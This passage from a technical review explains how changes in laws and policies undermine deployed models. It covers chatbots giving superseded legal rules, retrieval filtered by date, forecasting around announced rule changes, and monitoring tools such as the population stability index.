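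These figures overstate how often the models failed to follow the stricter policy. The study counted every post a model had first allowed as a conflict with that policy, including posts the policy also allows. Llama had allowed 127 posts. The published percentages imply that 99 of them were neither hateful nor offensive, and that the fine-tuned model removed 5 of these 99 and 22 (79%) of the 28 hateful or offensive posts. Instructions alone changed 61 of the 127 decisions, so they must have led the model to remove at least 33 of the 99. On this test, the fine-tuned model followed the stricter policy better than the model with instructions alone, although it scored less than half as high.

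Testing the same content under different rules avoids this problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) paired 265 images with different policies, so that almost every image was allowed under some and banned under others. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model, was right 51% of the time, about chance, while Gemini 3 Flash, the best general model tested, was right 74% of the time. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Llama Guard 4 was trained on its own list of harms and applies that list unless the operator supplies another.

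Song and colleagues trained a model on pairs of policies that gave opposite answers for the same image. Its accuracy was 86% on the kinds of policy it had seen in training, but 70% on new kinds, where human reviewers scored 90%.

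## Language models and superseded law

When someone asks a chatbot about tax, benefits or customs duties, the answer is the rule itself, so a change in the law changes the correct answer to the same question. This is concept shift. A credit-scoring model, by contrast, can still work after a rule change if the data stay similar.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, and its training cutoff is the date when that collection ends. The model can't state a rule that lawmakers wrote after that date unless it looks the rule up. It is also unreliable on a law passed shortly before the cutoff, because most of its training text on the subject still describes the previous law.

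### Answers from memory

Text about the old law may dominate a model's training data for years after the law changes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 cases in Indian law. On the formation of contracts, where the law is settled, each got at least 80% right. On ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related rulings, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2, which came out years after the amendment, so the training cutoff can't explain its errors. But ten cases is a small sample, and the amended law may be harder.

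Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, tested recall of amounts in Norwegian law, such as tax rates, student support and the basic amount used to calculate pensions. Each of the 880 questions asked for the value on a stated date, so outdated answers could be separated from other errors. Claude Opus 5.5, whose training data ran to June 2026, gave the correct value 46.7% of the time and an outdated one 6.5% of the time. Another 408 answers were wrong in a different way, and 359 of these matched no value in the rule's recorded history, so the most common error was an amount that had probably never been law.

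A second run, on five models, compared rules that changed before each model's cutoff with rules that changed after it. Outdated answers were 17.8 percentage points more common for the later group. But those rules also had more past values, so a guess had more chances to match one. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent old value, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 12.7.

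*Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026) quotes an audit of the Norwegian model Borealis 1 whose scoring rewarded confident, correct recall of legal thresholds. The auditors warned that the same behaviour produces confident errors once a threshold changes.

### A deduction that changed in mid-year

American taxpayers can subtract a fixed amount, the standard deduction, from their income before working out their federal tax. According to the Tax Policy Center, the deduction for a single filer in 2025 was $15,000 until Congress raised it to $15,750. The president signed the increase into law on 4 July 2025, but it applies to the whole tax year. The IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions* page confirms the $15,750 and gives $16,100 for 2026.

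Suppose a single person who earned $60,000 in 2025 asks a chatbot for the standard deduction. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *L-MARS*, put this question to a model working from memory. The model chose $15,350 from four options, an amount that was not the law before or after the act. When asked to reason step by step, it added an estimate for inflation to the 2024 amount of $14,600 and chose $15,350 again. The error would cost this person $48, since their last dollars of income are taxed at 12%.

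Retrieval means searching for documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. Imagine that the search returns a page from early 2025 giving $15,000, a page from August 2025 giving $15,750, and a page about 2026 giving $16,100. Several sensible ways of choosing between them fail:

- The newest page gives $16,100, which is for the wrong year and understates the tax by $42.
- The amount that appears most often could be $15,000, if older pages outnumber newer ones, and the person would overpay by $90.
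- The law in force when the person earned the money also gives $15,000 for wages paid in March, because the act reached back to January.

The system needs information on which tax year each amount covers and which page replaced which. Even if it retrieves only the current IRS page, which contains the right answer, it must choose among six amounts, for two tax years and three filing statuses, with 2026 listed first. Yuan and Wang's own system chose $15,750 after finding IRS sources.

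Yuan and Wang's full test had 50 multiple-choice questions on recent American law. GPT-5.4-mini got 84% right without search and 90% to 92% with it, a difference of only three or four questions.

### Retrieval and dates

Until the end of 2024, a German tenant who objected to an eviction notice had to send a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used a language model to help write 115 questions about changes like this one, and legal experts checked the questions. The researchers tested two models whose training data ended before the changes. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model reached the right legal outcome.

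| Model | Memory | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 83 to 87 |

The 40% overstates what ChatGPT-5.1 could do from memory. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and none of its answers got full marks for legal reasoning. It also never declined to answer, while Claude declined 22 times. Before the search begins, the date filter takes the date of the events from the question and removes every version of the law that was not in force on that date.

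Search engines that rank texts by similarity of meaning can hardly tell successive versions of a law apart because they look alike. For example, Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested eleven models on 209 questions about past versions of the code. On average, the models got 3.0% right from memory, 2.7% with the current text and 98.3% when the system retrieved the version for the date in the question.

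The two low figures follow from how the team chose the questions. It kept only those that every model had failed from memory, and the current text contained the answer to only one of them. The 98.3% is more informative because it covers models as different as GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 27B. However, each question asked for a single number, and giving one is easier than deciding a case.

Search can also miss the new document because it doesn't resemble the question. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), an engineer asks whether a software flaw is still unpatched. The search finds the report of the flaw, but ranks the note announcing the fix 420th among 2,300 documents, because the note uses different words. Search could miss a short act repealing a tax relief for the same reason.

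A model given only the old text may follow it even when it would have answered correctly without it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance, 100 of them in law. When shown one outdated document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document.

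Ahmed and colleagues then took 50 of these reversals and changed only the date of the question, so that the same old document was valid on one date and superseded on the other. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the old text had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Both models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. An outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

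One remedy is to store a rule's validity separately from its text. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) describes a deployed system that records when, where and to whom each document applies, and which document replaced it. The system uses these records to filter documents and answers only if the remaining ones are sufficient. The records need updating because a replacement usually appears after the system has stored the original.

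### Applying the right version

The newest version of a law is often the wrong one to apply to a particular case. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but a court deciding a dispute in 2023 may still have to apply the old law to a guarantee given in 2016. Transitional rules determine which law applies, and they have exceptions, for example where the old law had a gap.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them under the old statutes. They tested nine models on samples of these cases and scored how well each model's choice of provisions and versions matched the judgment. Every model scored above 70% on cases under the new Code and below 25% on cases under the old law. Between 69% and 94% of the errors came from applying the Code where an older statute governed.

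The models here are biased towards the new law, the opposite of the Indian result. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the same models correctly identified whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute at least 88% of the time. A brief hint about which law applies to earlier events raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to 47–50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from about 2% to 10–13%.

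*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's prediction of a court's decision follows a change in the statute. Courts have not ruled on most new wording, so the team worked out how each of 31 kinds of change should affect the decision and compared the model's predictions with those expected effects. For example, if a law raises the minimum value for an offence from 1,000 to 5,000, a theft of 3,000 should no longer qualify as that offence.

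The five models struggled when the decision should have changed, though they were reliable when it should have stayed the same. A model that ignored the amendment would show the same pattern. Large language models adapted better than the others only when the change concerned the length of a criminal sentence. All the models did worse when the change was implicit in the wording, and Han and colleagues suspect that the models match keywords.

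*Time Present and Time Past* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model answered a customs question with the 1969 act instead of the expected Customs Act of 2023, whether or not the relevant document was in its prompt.

The effect of giving a model the wrong version of a law depends on how the law has changed. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 1,670 questions from Thai court decisions. The models received the sections the court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand today. The researchers graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale used in Thai bar examinations. With today's text, scores fell by 0.45 points where an amendment had changed the relevant rule and by 0.79 points for questions involving repealed law. They did not fall where an amendment had changed only the wording.

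These losses are small partly because no model averaged more than 5.8 even with the right text. The wrong text also barely affected which sections the models cited. A reviewer who checked only that the cited section existed and was relevant would miss most of these errors.

### Stronger models

Many of the models in these experiments are now at least one generation old. In November 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues also ranked 33 models on 500 of the Thai questions, this time with a tool that searched the law in force at the time of each case. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 7.78 points, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7.28, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory, and all 6,157 sections it cited in that test existed. At the other extreme, 53% of the sections that Nemotron 3 Nano Omni cited from memory did not exist.

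Stronger models therefore have far more legal knowledge, but the comparison between old and current text covered only the 13 open-weight models. It is unknown how much an outdated document would mislead Claude Fable 5.1 on these questions.

Results on new tax rules vary just as widely. *Law And Order* (2026) had seven models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, turn the rules for tax year 2025 into programs that calculate returns. The share of test returns the programs got right ranged from none to all, depending on the model.

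All these results come from tests. None of the studies documents a deployed chatbot giving a real user a superseded rule, so they can't show how often that happens or how much harm it causes.

Legal benchmarks go out of date when the rules change, just as content-moderation test sets do. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked their own earlier benchmark, based on 2024 statutes, and found that 2.3% of its citations no longer matched the law two years later. One outdated citation was to the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand changed in 2025.

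## Anticipating a rule change before it takes effect

Most rules have an announcement date, so a deployer can often prepare a model before any data from the new policy regime exist. The work has five steps:

1. List the inputs, outcomes and thresholds that depend on a rule, and name the rule in each case.
2. Attach the rule's announcement, effective and expiry dates.
3. For each pending change, decide which type of shift it would cause.
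4. Estimate how large the shift would be.
5. Decide in advance what to do on the effective date, and what evidence would reverse that decision.

Most of these steps need knowledge of the rules more than statistics. Estimating the size of the shift is the hard part.

### What depends on which rule

To build the list, a deployer goes through the model's inputs one at a time and asks which law, programme or platform decides what ends up in that field. For the outcome, the question is which rules have to stay in force for the same circumstances to lead to the same result. Thresholds belong on the list because they depend on costs, which rules can change. With cases from credit, advertising, car sales and payments, the list might look like this:

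| What depends on the rule | Rule | Dates | Effect to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: missed student-loan payments | On-ramp that kept them off credit reports | Began October 2023, expired a year later | Measurement shift at expiry |
| Outcome: purchases after an ad | Apple's tracking prompt | Announced 2020, effective April 2021 | Measurement shift |
| Outcome: default after a job loss | Extra $600 a week in unemployment benefit | Expired at the end of July 2020 | Concept shift at expiry |
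| Outcome: electric-car sales | End of the US tax credit | Signed 4 July 2025, effective after 30 September | Anticipation effect, then a fall |
| Threshold: when to stop a payment | British refunds for fraud victims | Effective October 2024 | Missed frauds cost the bank more |

A rule that stayed the same throughout the training data is easy to miss because, as with the courier's speed limit, the data has no column for it. Expiry dates are also easy to miss, since a temporary programme can end without an announcement.

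Which remedy could work depends on the type of shift. If missed payments are about to disappear from credit reports, a lender needs another source for the same information, such as the loan balance. If a rule will halve the odds of default for everyone, subtracting a constant from each borrower's log-odds is enough. If relief will protect only people who lose their jobs, neither remedy works, and the lender may have to stop relying on the model for that group.

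The plan can be short. A shop expecting a tax might write that it will lower its sales forecast by 15% on 1 October, have a named analyst check sales after two weeks, and end the adjustment if sales have fallen by less than 5%. The Atlanta Fed also acted in advance when it switched GDPNow to the gold-adjusted version before falling gold imports could distort its second-quarter estimate.

### Dates as model inputs

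The most direct way to include a rule in a model is to add an input D that equals 1 while the rule is in force and 0 otherwise:

forecast = rest of the model + β · D

The coefficient β is the rule's effect, which the model learns by comparing periods with and without the rule. If the rule has never applied, the indicator D is 0 in every row of the training data. Then β · D is 0 for any value of β, so the data can't determine β. Most fitting software will drop the column or set β to zero, so the forecast doesn't change when the rule starts and D becomes 1.

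If a rule is recorded as a number, such as a tax rate, a model can learn from other values of the same rule. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well forecasters learn this way. It used 100 series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and gave the inputs known effects on the series. Each forecaster received a history of events in which inputs had changed, and had to forecast one more event given the inputs' future values. The skill score is the reduction in error compared with repeating the last value.

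Skill ranged from 48% to 85% when the new event repeated input values from the history, but from −7% to 50% when the inputs moved beyond the historical range. Claude Opus 4.8, the best overall, fell from 85% to 50%, and an untuned XGBoost model fell from 65% to 7%. XGBoost is built from decision trees, which can't extend a trend past the values in their training data. If tax rates have varied between 5% and 10%, a tree treats a 15% rate like a 10% one.

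Real reforms often change a rate, an exemption and a deadline together, which makes forecasting harder. On unseen values, Claude Opus 4.8 had a skill of 75% when one input changed and 19% when five did. A longer record of past events raised its skill on unseen values from 24% to 58%. The benchmark is still easier than forecasting the effects of most new laws, because each input had changed at least once before and the simulated systems never reacted before an event began.

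Telling a model when a rule takes effect can improve its forecasts even if the series contains no similar earlier rule, provided the model also has examples of other rule changes. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Thai infectious disease data from 1980 to 2021, cut into windows of 30 observations, each around a known policy change. A pretrained model received all but one of the windows as examples and forecast three observations ahead in the remaining one. Marking the date of the change reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before it. The benefit shrank as data from after the change came in.

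The model's inputs also included whether each policy was expected to push cases up or down, both with and without the date. The 25% therefore measures how much timing helps a forecaster who already has the expected direction and data on earlier episodes.

Dudley and colleagues also ran simulations without such a file. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on sequences in which the relationship between inputs and outputs switched at some point to an unrelated one. Just after the switch, models that didn't have its date were still applying the old relationship, and their errors were almost ten times as large as those of a model with no data. Models that had the date did about as well as a model with no data. A forecaster who knows only the date can therefore stop relying on the old relationship in time, but doesn't know the new one.

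### Lockdown dates and a year of electricity demand

*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) tests how useful dates are for forecasting real demand. Its model forecasts hourly load up to a year ahead from the calendar, holidays and expected temperatures. It also tracks the recent level and seasonal pattern of demand and assumes that both will continue. This assumption caused large errors in spring 2020, when demand fell during the lockdowns. Demand recovered soon afterwards, but the model carried the low level forward for the whole year.

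Once given the true lockdown dates for France and Germany, the model estimated that lockdowns had reduced load by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany, and it no longer treated the fall as permanent. The table gives the average error, in gigawatts, across 100 forecasts, each a year long.

| Model | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.761 | 2.324 |
| Full model with lockdown dates | 3.601 | 2.292 |
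| Model that doesn't track the recent level or season | 3.527 | 2.404 |

Including the lockdown dates reduced the error by 4% in France and 1% in Germany. In France, a simpler model without the dates did better still. It did not track the level of demand, so it did not carry the temporary fall forward. In Germany, tracking the level helped, and the model with dates was the most accurate of the three.

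These averages understate how much the lockdown dates helped in spring 2020, since most of the 100 forecasts started at other times. But the experiment overstates how well the method would work in practice, because nobody in April 2020 could have known the dates of later lockdowns. The model also assumed that every lockdown had the same effect, although people behaved differently as the pandemic went on.

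An input that jumps from 0 to 1 also assumes that everyone adapts overnight. An alternative is to let the effect grow along a curve:

w(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − τ)))

Here w is the share of the full effect that has arrived by time t, τ is the midpoint and κ is the speed. The share rises from 10% to 90% in about 1.5 periods when κ is 3 and about 15 periods when κ is 0.3.

*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) applied a version of this curve to data from Airbnb, where Katz works as a forecaster. The data covered the time between a booking and the moment the company records its fee, and that time changed in the pandemic. The model's 80% prediction intervals contained the true figure 79.6% of the time, compared with 66.1% for a model with a separate fixed effect for each period. The advantage disappeared for the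 length of guests' stays, where the pandemic's effect partly reversed. A curve that only rises suits a permanent rule, but not one that leads people to buy early and then stop buying.

### Borrowing from comparable episodes

A rule that is new in one place has often already applied somewhere else. Suppose a city is about to tax sugary drinks, and a supermarket chain there expects to sell 1,000 crates a week without the tax. Two other cities already have such a tax, and sales fell by 12% in one and 20% in the other. The chain can combine these effects:

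adjusted forecast = baseline + Σ wⱼαⱼ

Here αⱼ is the effect in past episode (or "donor") j, and wⱼ is that donor's weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the adjustment is 0.6 × (−12%) + 0.4 × (−20%) = −15.2%, and the forecast falls to 848 crates.

The weights should reflect how closely each donor resembles the target. Suppose the tax drives away mainly shoppers who live near the city boundary and can buy their drinks outside it. These shoppers make up 30% of customers in the first donor city, 40% in the second and 34% in the target city. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the target's share exactly, since 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34.

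*postshock* (Wang and Eck, 2026) presents software that automates this calculation. The software fits a time-series model to each donor, with an indicator for the period just after the shock, and takes the indicator's coefficient as αⱼ. It then looks for weights that bring the donors' weighted average characteristics as close as possible to the target's. By default, the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The baseline comes from a separate model of the target, fitted only to pre-shock data. The software doesn't check whether the characteristics were known at the time, so an analyst can accidentally use future information to set the weights.

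The paper's main example is a market shock rather than a rule change. It forecasts the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips for 9 March 2020 from five earlier episodes. The software gave a weight of 0.637 to an episode from November 2014 and 0.363 to one from September 2008. The adjustment lowered the forecast from $44.73 to $39.11. The actual price was $34.07, so the error fell from $10.66 to $5.04. Weighting all five episodes equally gave an error of $5.68, so most of the improvement came from using past episodes at all, and little from the choice of weights.

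One retrospective forecast is weak evidence, because its accuracy can depend on which past episodes the analysts use as donors. In one example, analysts forecast how much a fund of American financial shares would move after the 2016 presidential election. The error was 0.235 on the paper's scale when the donors were the 2012 election and two events around the Brexit vote, 1.517 when they were the three previous American elections, and 0.972 with all six donors. A deployer should therefore choose the donors, and write down the reasons, before the outcome is known.

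Borrowing should help when the typical effect of similar rules is large compared with the variation between episodes. Suppose these effects have an average μ and a standard deviation s. Ignoring the rule gives an expected squared error of μ² + s². Adjusting by the average effect from J donors gives s² + s²/J, if each donor's effect is measured exactly, so the adjustment helps when μ² is greater than s²/J. If sales had fallen by 20% in one city and risen by 12% in the other, the average would be −4% with a standard deviation of about 23%, and the chain would do better to leave its forecast unchanged.

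Lin and Eck, who proposed the method, found the same pattern in the simulations for *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information* (2020). Averaging the donors' effects cut the forecast error from 49 to 16 when those effects varied little, but only from 83 to 73 when they varied twenty times as much. In the second case, weighting the donors by similarity instead raised the error to 89. Lin and Eck also proved that the adjustment reduces expected error under certain conditions, but only for forecasts of the average level in a simple model that predicts a series from its own past. Wang and Eck caution that this guarantee does not automatically extend to the other models and longer horizons that their software supports.

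Another limitation, especially for taxes, is that the software adds the same adjustment to every future period. In the washing-machine example, sales rose by 30 in March and fell by 30 in April, so a single number would be wrong in at least one of those months. An analyst can instead estimate a separate effect for each month before and after the date, but each estimate then rests on less data. Donors can also recover at a different speed from the target, as Italian electricity demand did when French forecasters used it as a donor.

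People may also respond differently to a rule change because they have seen similar ones before, as Lucas's argument implies. After a third tax rise in three years, shoppers could stock up before an expected fourth.

### Testing a specified shift

A stress test starts from the model instead of the forecast. It measures how much worse the model would become if a particular part of the data changed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, split the variables into some that stay fixed, some that may change and the rest:

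p(data) = p(rest | changing, fixed) · p(changing | fixed) · p(fixed)

Their method replaces only the middle factor. It looks for the part of the existing data on which the model does worst, while keeping the original distribution of the fixed variables.

Suppose a hospital's model makes errors on 30% of patients who had a blood test and 5% of those who did not. If doctors test 20 of every 100 otherwise similar patients, the overall error rate is 10%. The half with the highest expected error rate consists of all 20 tested patients and 30 untested ones, so 40% of that half were tested and its error rate is 15%. The hospital can therefore estimate, without collecting new data, that the model's error rate would rise to 15% if a new guideline doubled the rate of testing.

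The researchers checked the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors ordered a certain test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and for 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. Using only the first hospital's records, the method estimated the model's accuracy at the higher testing rate, and the estimate was close to the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital. Doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly, but the model did worse as testing became less selective.

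This kind of evaluation can only reweight cases that exist. If no patient without a fever has ever had the test, the data can't show what a rule requiring it for everyone would do. The result also applies to a rule change only if the variables held fixed include everything that influenced both the doctors' decision to test and the outcome. If doctors test patients who look ill, and the records don't show how ill they look, the patients tested under a new rule will be healthier than those tested before, and the old error rate of 30% would be a poor estimate of the new one.

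For forecasts over time, a cruder test is to insert the expected change into old data. *SynForecast* (2026) does this with 300 artificial monthly series, raising or lowering the level by three standard deviations at a chosen month. A method that repeats the value from the same month of the previous year was unaffected unless the break fell within the last year. A neural network that used only the last 18 months of data became much less accurate when the break fell inside that window, but earlier breaks hardly affected it. AutoETS, a statistical method that uses the whole history, lost only a little accuracy once a break was at least six months old. A deployer can therefore estimate in advance how long each of its models will be less accurate after a rule takes effect.

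### Delays, court rulings and reversals

Announced rules do not always take effect. The American rule on medical debts never did, because a judge struck it down. Banks and retailers rarely publish how they allow for this possibility, but public forecasters do. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress, bases its main projections on current law. It shows the effects of other policies under discussion separately, because projections that included its guesses about future laws would be hard to interpret. A company can do the same by keeping one forecast for the rules in force and one for each pending change, so that it can switch forecasts the day a court rules.

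Forecasters sometimes need a single figure for the effect of a proposed regulation. In an older letter to Congressman John Spratt, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) explained that it typically counts half of the possible effect when a rule is quite uncertain, as it did for proposed limits on how states fund Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. CBO noted that this could represent either a rule certain to have half its maximum effect or a 50% chance of the full effect.

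These are equivalent for a budget total but not for a decision. Suppose the drinks tax has a 50% chance of starting on time, a 30% chance of starting six months late and a 20% chance of never starting. The expected fall in sales is then 7.6% (half of 15.2%) for the first six months and 12.2% after that, which gives forecasts of 924 and 878 crates. But actual sales will be about 1,000 crates without the tax or 848 with it, not 924.

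The best order size depends on what each mistake costs. If a missing crate costs the shop $3 in lost profit and a leftover one costs $1, the shop should order 1,000 crates unless the chance that the tax is in force exceeds 75%. It should therefore order 1,000 crates a week for the first six months, when that chance is 50%, and 848 afterwards, when it is 80%. If a court rules earlier, the shop can update the probabilities without refitting any model.

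A court can also cancel a rule after companies have adapted to it. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced a limit on credit card late fees, generally $8. In anticipation, Synchrony Financial, a large issuer of store-branded cards, planned to raise its interest rates to 34.99%. The National Consumer Law Center (2024), a campaign group, questioned whether the increase was necessary. A federal judge scrapped the limit after a year of litigation, and American Banker's *Synchrony breathes sigh of relief after CFPB rule's demise* reports that Synchrony did not plan to undo the changes it had made to compensate. The CFPB's *The High Cost of Retail Credit Cards* found that the largest issuers of store cards told customers in 2024 of higher rates and new charges for paper statements, though it doesn't attribute these to the late-fee limit.

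If a court strikes down a rule after a lender has adjusted to it, the lender's models have to work under conditions that have never existed before. Suppose a credit card issuer earns $200 from a customer who repays and loses $2,000 on one who defaults, so it breaks even on applicants with a default risk of 200/2,200, or 9.1%. A limit on late fees that cut its earnings per repaying customer by $40 would lower the break-even risk to 7.4%. If the issuer raises its interest rates to earn the $40 back and a court then removes the limit, it earns $240 and breaks even at 10.7%. An issuer that had considered only the limit and no limit would have planned for 7.4% and 9.1%. Its default model may also be out of date, because some customers who could repay at the old interest rate will struggle at the new one.

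## Monitoring for a rule change

A plan made before the effective date rests on guesses about how large the shift will be and when it will arrive. Monitoring checks those guesses against new data, which arrive in stages. For a loan approved on the day a rule takes effect, the stages look like this:

| Time after approval | What the lender can see | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The application and the model's score | Changes in who applies or in how the data record them |
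| One to three months | First missed payments | Early, unreliable signs of a change in defaults |
| Twelve months | Whether the borrower defaulted | Changes in defaults |

Label delay varies widely between fields. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a range of 30 to 180 days for fraud. In Leest and colleagues' music-streaming example, the delay is 37 days, because the model scores subscriptions a week before they expire and a customer counts as lost after 30 days without renewal.

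### The population stability index

Lenders usually check inputs and scores with the population stability index (PSI). It sorts cases into bands and compares the share in each band now, aᵢ, with the share when developers built the model, eᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose the share of applicants in the low score band has fallen from 20% to 10%, the share in the high band has risen from 20% to 30%, and the middle band has stayed at 60%.

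| Score band | Then (e) | Now (a) | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.11 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual rule of thumb, under which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. The example is just above 0.1, so it counts as a small change.

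These thresholds don't depend on sample size. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use them without reference to error rates. Even when nothing has changed, the index averages about (k − 1)/m for k bands and m new cases, if the original sample was much larger. With ten bands and 100 new loans, that average is 0.09, and the index passes 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 new loans, it almost never does.

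A rule change can also make the index infinite by emptying a band that had cases or adding cases to one that was empty. This happens when a reporting rule removes a category from credit files or a health authority introduces a new diagnosis code. Adding a small count to every band keeps the index finite, but its value then depends on the size of that count.

The index also does not distinguish a change in the customers from a change in the records. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that checks everybody's credit file for marketing purposes. Every file then shows one more enquiry, and a model that treats recent enquiries as a bad sign rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. They also warn against monitoring only the average predicted risk, because two inputs can move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

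### What inputs and scores can't reveal

If a rule changes only p(y | x), every aᵢ equals its eᵢ, so every logarithm is zero and the index is too. After the speed limit fell, the index would have stayed at zero for the courier's inputs, and also for the predictions, because the model computes them from those inputs.

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy without outcomes, but they have the same weakness. Confidence-based performance estimation uses the model's own probabilities. If the model gives 1,000 borrowers an average default risk of 4%, the method predicts 40 defaults, even if a rule change has raised the true risk to 6%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that such estimates become biased under concept shift and typically make the model look better than it is.

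In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) monitor how a model uses its inputs. For each prediction they compute Shapley values, which divide the difference between that prediction and the average into a contribution from each input. They then train a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones using these contributions. If the second model does no better than chance, the deployed model is using its inputs much as before.

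In one test, two inputs that had been independent became slightly correlated. A standard test on each input separately detected no change in 50,000 cases (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the inputs' contributions to the predictions had clearly changed (p < 10⁻¹⁴⁷). In another test, an input unrelated to the outcome shifted, which set off the input test but left the contributions the same. The second result is useful for rule changes like the credit bureaus' deletion of small medical debts, when a lender whose model barely used those debts needed no alarm.

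They also trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, then compared its explanations with those for other states and Puerto Rico in 2018. Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of citizenship status. But these explanations depend only on the inputs and the model, so they too would have stayed the same after the courier's speed limit changed. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect concept shift.

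### How long the outcomes take

Suppose a lender's model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, and a rule change has raised the true rate to 6%. The number of finished loans needed to detect this is

n = [z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The old default rate, p₀, is 0.04 and the new rate, p₁, is 0.06. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80% chance of catching the change, z₂ is 0.842. The term in brackets is 0.522, so n is about 680. In 680 loans, the old rate would produce about 27 defaults and the new rate about 41. The test raises an alarm at 36 or more defaults.

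A lender that makes 170 loans a month needs four months to make the 680 loans required to detect a rise in the default rate to 6%. A default usually means three missed payments within a 12-month period, so the last of those outcomes arrives 16 months after the rule's effective date. Detecting a rise to 5% would require about 2,560 loans, nearly four times as many.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that raises an alarm when a model's precision falls by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm came soon after the decline began. When they arrived a week late, it came several steps late. When they arrived a month late, it never came, but the simulation ran for only 20 steps and the delay took up 18 of them, so the test doesn't show that outcomes that arrive a month late are useless for monitoring.

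Proving that a model still meets its error limit can take even more data than detecting a decline. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labelled cases it takes to certify, with an 80% chance of success, that the error rate in each of fifty groups is below 10%. Each group needs 450 cases if the true rate is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%. A rule change that pushes a model's error rate close to the limit can therefore make certification impractical while the model still meets the limit.

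### Early outcomes

A lender can detect the change sooner by tracking first missed payments. Suppose 10% of new borrowers normally miss a payment within three months, and the rule change raises this by half, to 15%, in line with the rise in defaults. The lender can detect that increase with about 250 loans, and has to observe each one for only three months instead of twelve.

The shortcut works only if early trouble still leads to default as often as it used to, and a rule change can alter that rate. Suppose 10% of borrowers used to miss an early payment, and 30% of them defaulted, compared with 1.1% of the others, for an overall default rate of 4%. If borrowers have stimulus money in the bank when they take out loans, perhaps only 7% will miss an early payment. Applying the old default rates would then give a forecast of 3.1%, although many of these borrowers may fall behind once the money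 runs out.

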